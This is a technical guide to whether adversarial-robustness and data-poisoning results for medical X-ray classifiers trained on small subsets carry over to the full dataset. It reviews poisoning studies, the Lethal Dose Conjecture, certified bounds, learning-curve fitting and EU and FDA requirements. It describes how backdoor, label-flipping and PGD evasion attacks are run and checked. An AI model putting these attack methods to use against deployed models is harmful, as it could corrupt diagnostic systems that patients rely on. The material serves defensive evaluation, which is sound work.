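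Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for running too few trials. The original feature collision and convex polytope studies used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always with the same pre-trained models and mostly with one pair of classes. A study of hidden-trigger backdoors reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 trials, 9 with 30 and 5 with 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues' own standard is 100 trials with randomly chosen targets and classes, but the error bars in the first size experiment imply only about 50 trials per data point for the two triggerless attacks.

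For the X-ray team, 100 trials on the subset take about as much computation as two on the full set, if both use the same number of epochs. But even a few full-set trials could detect a large change in the attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds in 95% of subset trials and in none of five full-set trials, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, tested an attack meant to make a model give most images the same label. They took a network that was 81% accurate on CIFAR-10 and continued training it on 100, 500 or 1,000 images, after poisoning 10% to 50% of them. Their baseline attack changed only the labels, while their own attack also altered the images. The table gives the error rate on test images.

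| Poison share | Attack | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Changed labels | 19.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| 10% | Zhao and Lao's attack | 19.0% | 23.8% | 36.4% |
| 30% | Changed labels | 18.8% | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| 30% | Zhao and Lao's attack | 19.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |
| 50% | Changed labels | 19.0% | 22.4% | 30.1% |
| 50% | Zhao and Lao's attack | 22.3% | 70.2% | 55.4% |

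On the smallest set, of 100 images, the network's error rate was already about 19% before the attack, so changing labels had almost no effect, even when half of them were wrong. On 1,000 images with half the labels wrong, the error rate rose by 11 percentage points. A team that tested only on 100 images could mistakenly conclude that the model resists wrong labels.

The 100-image set may look safe mainly because the model hardly trained on it. Zhao and Lao used batches of 128 and 20 epochs at every size, which gives about 20 weight updates for 100 images, 80 for 500 and 160 for 1,000, all with a very low learning rate. Training on the 100 images for 160 updates would show how much of the difference comes from training length.

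Training length alone can't easily explain why their own attack did more damage with 500 images than with 1,000 at the larger poison shares. They give no error bars for these results, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. When they targeted a single class instead, the damage kept growing with training set size. With half the images poisoned, accuracy on trucks fell by 5 points after training on 100 images, 24 points on 500 and 51 on 1,000. The effect of training set size therefore depended on the attacker's goal, even among one research group's attacks on one network.

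### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These experiments test particular attacks on particular models. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison the best possible defence could withstand. Let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which any suitable learning method can classify a given test image reliably. The conjecture is that, with N training examples, the largest number of poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate is at most of the order of

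N / n

The attacker may add and remove training examples and knows the distribution of the clean data. The smallest sample that is informative enough to classify a given image has n examples. If N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains about one poisoned example on average, so it is no longer reliably clean.

If n = 100, the tolerated number of poisoned images under the conjecture is on the order of 20 for a training set of 2,000 and 1,000 for a set of 100,000. Both are 1% of the training set, so the tolerated count grows with the data while the share stays the same. These are not exact limits, because the conjecture leaves out a constant factor.

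The value of n depends on the test image. For an unusual X-ray that takes 5,000 examples to learn, the scale on the full set is only 20. The subset doesn't contain enough examples to classify that X-ray reliably even without poison. An average over all test images could hide these differences between images.

Wang and colleagues proved the scaling in three simplified settings:

- The examples already fall into perfectly separate groups, and the learner only has to find the label for each group.
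- The inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise the label of each one.
- The examples in each class form a round cloud with normally distributed noise.

The proofs also exclude learners that ignore the training labels, such as one that always predicts "normal". For neural networks trained on X-rays, the N/n rule is still a conjecture, and nobody can calculate n from the number of images alone.

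A defence based on voting shows how tolerance can grow with N. The team divides the training images into separate groups of 100, trains one model on each group, and takes a majority vote. With 2,000 images there are 20 models. If 16 vote for the right label and 4 for the wrong one, an attacker must add or remove at least six images to change the result, because each change affects only one model. With 100,000 images and the same proportion of votes, the attacker must make at least 300 changes. If the conjecture is right and each model learns as efficiently as possible, no defence can beat this kind of voting by more than a constant factor.

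Wang and colleagues improved this defence with stronger data augmentation, which let each model learn from fewer images. At similar accuracy, the vote could provably withstand roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on a collection of German traffic signs. Pre-training could help in the same way if it reduces n and the pre-trained model is clean.

The N/n rule is compatible with the near-constant poison counts in backdoor experiments, because the conjecture limits what the best defence can withstand, and an ordinary model may fail with far less poison. With N = 100,000 and n = 100, the limit is on the scale of 1,000 poisoned images, but a backdoor could still succeed against an ordinary model with only 250. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical result suggesting that attacks are defendable when the poison count grows more slowly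 than the training set. A constant count meets that condition, so the success of such backdoors may reflect a weakness of ordinary training that a better method could fix. The team therefore can't treat N/n as a safe number of poisoned images for its own classifier.

### What certified bounds add

When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. A certified bound proves that no attack within stated limits can reduce performance below a certain level. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates such bounds by computing, after each training update, a range for every weight that includes all the values the permitted poisoning could produce. A test image counts towards certified accuracy if every model within the final ranges classifies it correctly.

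They tested the method on OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans, using a small network that classifies scans as normal or abnormal. They first trained the network without scans showing drusen (deposits under the retina), the rarest abnormal class. They then fine-tuned only the last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen, and assumed that an attacker could have altered some of the drusen scans.

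Fine-tuning on unpoisoned data improved the model. When the attacker could alter about 500 scans per batch by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of the original pre-trained model. When the attacker could only change labels, this took at least 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. The certificate guarantees that fine-tuning below these levels leaves the model at least as accurate as before on the tested scans. It gives no such guarantee at higher levels, though an attack could still fail.

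An earlier paper on the same method, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), describes an actual attack on this task. Labelling randomly chosen drusen scans as healthy reduced accuracy significantly, but not beyond the certified bounds. Random errors are probably not the worst attack, so the worst case could lie anywhere between the measured accuracy and the bound.

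The guarantee holds only for the stated attack and training procedure. It allows for an attacker who knows the model, the data and all the training settings, which is a cautious assumption. But it covers only the fine-tuning stage, so it offers no protection if someone has already poisoned the pre-trained weights. Its limits also apply to each batch, so a limit of 500 altered scans does not mean 500 in the whole training set.

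Other experiments by Sosnin and colleagues suggest that small sets can make the bounds less useful, although the team did not vary the number of retinal scans. On household electricity data, larger batches gave tighter bounds for the same number of poisoned examples, because each batch contained more clean data. On an artificial dataset of 128 points, the fast method they used for the scans took about two seconds and gave weight ranges with a total width of 340, while a more exact method took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15. A weak certificate on 2,000 X-rays could therefore come from the fast method's approximations, even if the model is fairly resistant to poisoning.

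Voting among separately trained models gave stronger certificates than the fast method in a comparison on handwritten digits. The published voting results used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours of computation, while the fast method took a few seconds. A subset of 2,000 X-rays is too small to give each of 3,000 models a different image.

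## Deciding whether a small-set result will hold on the full set

The X-ray team can't use a general rule to predict whether a result from 2,000 images will hold for 100,000, because the effect of training set size varies with the attack, the defence and the measure. It can train at several sizes, check whether the results rise or fall as the set grows, and save full-set training for the comparison it will base its decision on.

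### A procedure

1. Write down the conclusion to carry over and whether it is a level, a ranking or a direction. Include the attack, the perturbation bound or poison budget, and the measure, as in "Defence B has higher robust accuracy than defence A under 20-step PGD with ε = 4/255", which is a ranking.
2. Train each option at three or four sizes, each about three times the last, on nested subsets with repeated draws. For poisoning, decide beforehand whether to hold the poison count or the poison share constant.
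3. Plot clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success against training set size, with intervals. A logarithmic axis gives every tripling the same width.
4. Look for lines that cross, bend or jump, and for gaps between options that keep widening or shrinking.
5. Before training at the largest subset size, predict its result from the smaller ones. If the prediction misses by more than chance would explain, don't extend the trend any further.
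6. Confirm the decisive comparison on the full set.

Roughly tripling the size each time limits the computation needed. One run each at 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 images uses a total of 44,000 images per epoch, less than half as many as one run on the full set. *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* describes a more thorough design for tables of patient data, usually with ten evenly spaced sizes from 500 to 50,000 and ten random subsets at each size. One pass through all the subsets covers about 2.5 million records. For the X-ray team, that would be equivalent to 25 epochs on the full set for each option.

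A team rarely needs to predict the level of evasion on the full set, because it will train the final model anyway and can measure the level on that model. Attacking 1,000 test images with ten PGD steps takes 10,000 gradient computations, a tenth of what one ordinary epoch on the full set takes. Measuring a level of poisoning requires training another full-set model on poisoned data, so a good prediction from smaller sets saves much more computation.

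### Two defences that change places

Suppose the team compares two defences at four training set sizes. Each score is the average robust accuracy of five runs, and the 95% interval for the difference between the defences extends 4 percentage points either side of the estimate.

| Training images | Defence A | Defence B | B's lead, with interval | What the team would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
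| 1,000 | 30% | 24% | −6 (−10 to −2) | A is better |
| 3,000 | 33% | 31% | −2 (−6 to 2) | No clear winner |
| 10,000 | 35% | 38% | 3 (−1 to 7) | No clear winner |
| 30,000 | 36% | 44% | 8 (4 to 12) | B is better |

With 1,000 training images, the team would choose A with some confidence. A is the correct choice at that size, and more repetitions with 1,000 images would only make the team more confident in it. The interval accounts for chance but not for the effect of a larger training set.

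The first sign that the ranking may not hold comes at 3,000 images, where A's lead has fallen from 6 points to 2. If B kept gaining 4 points on A with each tripling of the training set, it would overtake A at about 5,000 images. A team that looked only at the ranking would see no change until 10,000.

After training on 10,000 images, the team could train each defence 15 more times at the same size. This would at best halve the interval, and could show that B is slightly better at 10,000. The same computation would let the team train each defence five times on 30,000 images. This is the better use of the computation because it also shows how the gap changes with training set size.

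The next run should be defence B on the full set, which the team needs anyway if B is going into the product. If that model reaches about 48% robust accuracy, A would have to gain 12 points to match it, and A gained only 1 point when the training set grew from 10,000 to 30,000. Training A on the full set would then probably be a waste. If B reaches only 38%, the trend has not held and training A on the full set is worthwhile.

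The team also needs an undefended model trained on the full set to check that B helps at all. If B is adversarial training, this model takes much less compute to train than the one with B.

### Fitting a curve to the results

Instead of judging the trend by eye, the team can fit a learning curve, usually an inverse power law:

error(n) = a · n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training images and c is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The rest of the error shrinks as n grows, and b sets how fast. Using ten times as many images reduces the error above the floor to 35% of its previous value if b = 0.46, but only to 81% if b = 0.09.

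The error here is 100% minus robust accuracy. The first row below comes from a curve fitted to defence A's four results. The other two rows come from curves for defence B, one with a floor of zero and one with a floor of 40%.

| Curve for the error, in % | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 183 · n^(−0.46) + 62.4 | 30% | 33% | 35% | 36% | 37% | 38% |
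| B: 141 · n^(−0.09) | 24% | 31% | 38% | 44% | 50% | 100% |
| B: 179 · n^(−0.23) + 40 | 23% | 32% | 38% | 43% | 47% | 60% |

(The percentages are the robust accuracies that each curve predicts.)

Both curves for B pass within one percentage point of all four results, so those results aren't enough to choose between them. At 100,000 images the curves differ by only 3 points, and both put B well ahead of A. But B would need more than a million images to reach 60% robust accuracy on one curve, and would never reach it on the other. The team can use the fit to predict one step ahead, but not to work out how much data would make the model safe.

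The formula has three unknowns, so it can usually fit three points exactly even if it is wrong, and testing it requires a fourth. In this example, curves fitted to the first three results predict 36% for A and 44% for B at 30,000, which matches what the team measured.

### Sample-size planning in medicine

Medical researchers use these curves to decide how many cases to label. They train on the cases they have, fit the curve, and solve for the number of cases needed to reach their target. In *Machine Learning for Diagnosis of Hematologic Diseases in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the fitted curve predicted that 85% accuracy on spine scans would require more than 553 training samples. A team can also compare the predicted improvement with the price of labels and stop when the next batch is no longer worth buying. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews this use.

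Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, tested how accurately curves fitted to results from smaller training sets predict the accuracy measured with larger ones. They trained classifiers on sentences about smoking from patient records and on a set of waveforms, adding 16 examples at a time and averaging 100 runs at each size.

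Over 568 fits, the average error on each of the 12 learning curves was between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points. The worst fit was off by 11.4 points, more than B's lead over A at 30,000 images. Predictions improved quickly as the number of examples used for fitting rose from 80 to 200.

Figueroa and colleagues gave results from larger training sets more weight in the fit, which worked better than weighting all sizes equally. *How much data is needed to train a medical image deep learning* (2015) also gave larger sets more weight, for a network that recognises body parts, because accuracy varied less with 100 or 200 training images than with 5 or 10.

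*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) also found encouraging results on chest X-rays. The slope of the fitted curve at 50 training images correlated strongly with the AUC at which performance levelled off. But a correlation across many models and diseases doesn't show how far off the prediction could be for any one model and disease.

A learning curve that closely fits the small-set results may still predict the full-set result poorly. *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) reports typical deviations below 0.001 within the measured range, but leaves open whether the curve can predict beyond it. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the type of curve that fits best may not predict best. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical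 Prediction Models* (2026) describes extrapolation accuracy as variable. These findings all concern performance on clean data, and attacks add further problems.

### Why the curve can fail under attack

If a and b are positive, the error predicted by the formula can only fall as the training set grows. *Sample size determination via learning-type curves* (2023) likewise explicitly assumes that expected performance never gets worse with more data. Robust accuracy can violate this assumption, because attack success can rise along with clean accuracy.

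Suppose clean accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, 85% and 90% over four training set sizes, while attack success goes from 50% to 65%, 75% and 70%. Robust accuracy is then 30%, 26%, 21% and 27%. A team that stopped at the third size would predict a further decline. Fitting clean accuracy and attack success separately would show why robust accuracy fell, but wouldn't predict its rise at the fourth size.

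A backdoor's success rate can rise abruptly as the training set grows. In experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the clean-label backdoor rarely worked on sets of up to 20,000 images but nearly always worked on 50,000. Fitting a smooth curve to the results from the smaller sets would not have predicted this. A team that expects a threshold should vary the poison count directly.

Some researchers deal with a bend by fitting two curves, as in *scClassify*, a program that identifies cell types from gene activity, where a single power law fitted poorly at some small sample sizes. Two curves can describe a bend within the measured range but can't predict one beyond it.

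A defence's best settings may also change with training set size. In the theoretical model of *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020), the best perturbation bound for training depends on the amount of data. A curve measured with the same bound at every size could therefore understate what the defence would achieve on the full set after retuning.

### A test of curve fitting on attacked images

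The most thorough test of such fits comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained networks on artificial images made to resemble CIFAR-10, and modelled the loss on attacked test images as

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the floor. For a network of fixed size, this is the same curve as before, with c equal to A/N^α + E. A larger network therefore has a lower floor, and a team that tests a small network on its subset and a large one on the full set is moving between two curves.

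The formula's main constants were fitted to 40 training runs, covering eight networks and five training set sizes from 5 million to 100 million images. Two more constants, for image quality, were fitted to three more collections. The formula then accurately predicted the loss on two held-out collections. It fitted poorly once the lowest-quality images were included, and a more complicated formula was needed to cover all the images.

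This shows that robust performance can follow a smooth curve, at least for one defence and one kind of attack. But the held-out collections were no larger than the ones used for fitting, so they tested the formula on images of a different quality, not on larger training sets. The smallest training set was 50 times the size of the X-ray team's full set, far above the sizes where adversarial training can switch from harmful to helpful. With few exceptions, the networks saw each image only once, so more images also meant longer training.

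The result for low-quality images may matter to hospitals. If 2,000 X-rays have careful labels and the other 98,000 have labels from software, a curve fitted to the careful ones may not extend to the rest. (Bartoldson and colleagues varied the quality of the images, not the labels, so this is only an analogy.)

The long-range predictions depended on the fitting method. For a compute budget thousands of times larger than that of the largest run, three methods predicted losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 on the same collection. The lowest prediction came from a curve without a floor, and it is below the floors of 0.55 and 0.56 estimated by the other two methods.

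They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, compared with 74% for their best model. To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that this model got wrong. If people would also recognise the images the model got right, human accuracy would average about 90.5%. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, they classed 727 of the images as invalid because the original label no longer matched what was visible. An error floor may therefore come from the attack making the task impossible. The X-ray team could ask a radiologist to read the attacked images that every model gets wrong before it decides that more data wouldn't help.

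A curve for clean accuracy can't replace one for robust accuracy. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it does ordinary training.

Other types of curve also have limits. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a straight line to attack success against the logarithm of parameter count. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and predicts negative attack success for larger models, so it can only summarise models in the range they tested.

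### Warning signs

| What the team sees | Why the result may not carry over | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy near chance | The model has learned little that an attack could disrupt | Use a larger subset or pre-trained weights |
| Attack success near 0% or 100% | Real differences between options have no room to show | Change ε or the poison count until attack success is somewhere in the middle |
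| Overlapping intervals | The ranking may be due to chance even at this size | Calculate the interval for the difference, then decide whether to repeat |
| A ranking that changes between the two largest sizes | It could change again, or the new leader could pull away | Train at one more size, or train both options on the full set |
| A gap that shrinks at every step | The options may cross beyond the largest subset | Estimate where they would cross, and test beyond that point |

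Chance level depends on the task. A clean accuracy of 55% is poor with two equally common diagnoses but quite good with 14. If 90% of the X-rays are normal, a model that always answers "normal" has 90% clean accuracy, so the team should also look at accuracy for each class.

Saturation is easy to miss in a table of robust accuracies. If clean accuracy is 60% and the attack succeeds 99% of the time, the model still classifies only about 6 of 1,000 test images correctly under attack. A defence that doubled this number would add only six correct images, which could easily be due to chance.

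Overlapping intervals are the least conclusive sign, because the interval for the difference may still exclude zero.

A result can fail on the full set without showing any of these signs first. In the example of the two defences, the difference at 1,000 images was clear and robust accuracy was moderate. A team that tested only at that size could not have seen a ranking change or a shrinking gap.

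### When a cheap test is enough

Some faults show up at any training set size, and a subset of 2,000 images is the right place to look for them. The most useful fault to catch early is a broken attack. One sign of a broken attack is that its success rate falls as ε grows or as PGD takes more steps.

A very large bound gives an even simpler check. With ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which the model can give only one label. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of images that have that label. If PGD leaves a two-class model 80% accurate on a balanced test set at this bound, the attack is failing and the model isn't robust.

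Poisoning tests need a similar check. The team can put the trigger on half the images of one class and give them the attacker's label. If the backdoor still fails, the likely cause is a mistake in the code, such as augmentation that crops out the trigger. A failure with 20 poisoned images doesn't mean much until the team has done this check.

A subset is also usually enough to show that an undefended model is vulnerable. If white-box PGD at one or two grey levels reduces robust accuracy to 2%, the team has good reason to expect that the full-set model will need a defence too. Sun and colleagues found that robustness recovered with more data on tiny images, but this recovery is too uncertain to count on for X-rays, and checking the final model takes little effort.

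Rejecting a defence takes more evidence than rejecting an undefended model, because some defences start to help only with more images. A defence that loses by 15 points at both 2,000 and 20,000 images is reasonable to drop.

### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to tell which results come from the final model and which ones the team has extrapolated:

- the number of original images and patients at each training set size, how the team drew the subsets, and how many times it repeated the draw and the training
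- the network, its starting weights, the image resolution, the number of epochs and updates, and the rule for stopping
- the attack, with its perturbation bound, number of steps and step size, what the attacker knows, and the data behind any substitute model
- for poisoning, both the poison count and the poison share, and the result for an unpoisoned model
- clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success at every size, with intervals and the denominator of each
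- whether the conclusion is a level, a ranking or a direction, and whether the team confirmed it on the full set

A short statement about the two defences could read: "On subsets of 1,000 to 30,000 X-rays, with five runs each, defence B overtook A between 3,000 and 10,000 images. At 30,000, it led by 8 points (95% interval 4 to 12). One run of B on all 100,000 images had a robust accuracy of 48%. The team did not train A on the full set." The last sentence is needed because, without a full-set run of A, the ranking at that size is still a prediction.

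### What the EU and the FDA ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, including image classifiers that need an outside assessment under medical device law. The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should take steps to prevent. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

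The duty to defend against such attacks is flexible. The fifth paragraph, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them "where appropriate", and it sets no perturbation bound, poison budget or minimum robust accuracy.

The Act also uses "robustness" differently from most researchers. In Article 15, the term covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise separates adversarial causes of failure from others, such as a shift in the data. A manufacturer would therefore report PGD and backdoor tests as cybersecurity evidence.

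These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I of the Act, which include medical device law, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The often-quoted date of 2 December 2027 applies to the uses listed in Annex III.

The AI Act's requirements for medical devices could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may then limit particular requirements, including those in Article 15. Systems on the market before August 2028 generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A manufacturer that plans to retrain such a system on a larger dataset after that date should find out whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

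In January 2025, the US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that lists data poisoning and model evasion among the risks. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain why their cybersecurity testing suits their model's risks. This testing should include at least penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed inputs. An X-ray altered by PGD is a well-formed image, so fuzz testing is unlikely to reveal weakness to evasion.

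The FDA suggests adversarial training as one possible defence against both evasion and poisoning. For evasion, it asks manufacturers to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy. That loss can change with training set size, so an estimate from a subset may not apply to a model trained on the full set. The FDA also wants confidence intervals with all performance estimates.

The draft isn't binding, and the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft for comment in October 2026. The FDA may already be asking about these risks in practice. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in its questions about AI cybersecurity, including data poisoning, even for products that don't connect to the internet. (Hogan Lovells is a law firm that advises manufacturers, so it sees these questions directly but also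 has an interest in stressing them.)

Neither Article 15 nor the FDA draft appears to address robustness tests on models trained with less data. The FDA comes closest when it asks manufacturers to describe any differences between the tested and released versions of a model and assess how they could affect safety and effectiveness. A model trained on 2,000 X-rays has different weights from one trained on 100,000, even if the code is identical. A manufacturer that relied on subset results would probably have to explain why they still hold for the released model. For evasion attacks, the simplest way to show this would be to attack the released model directly.
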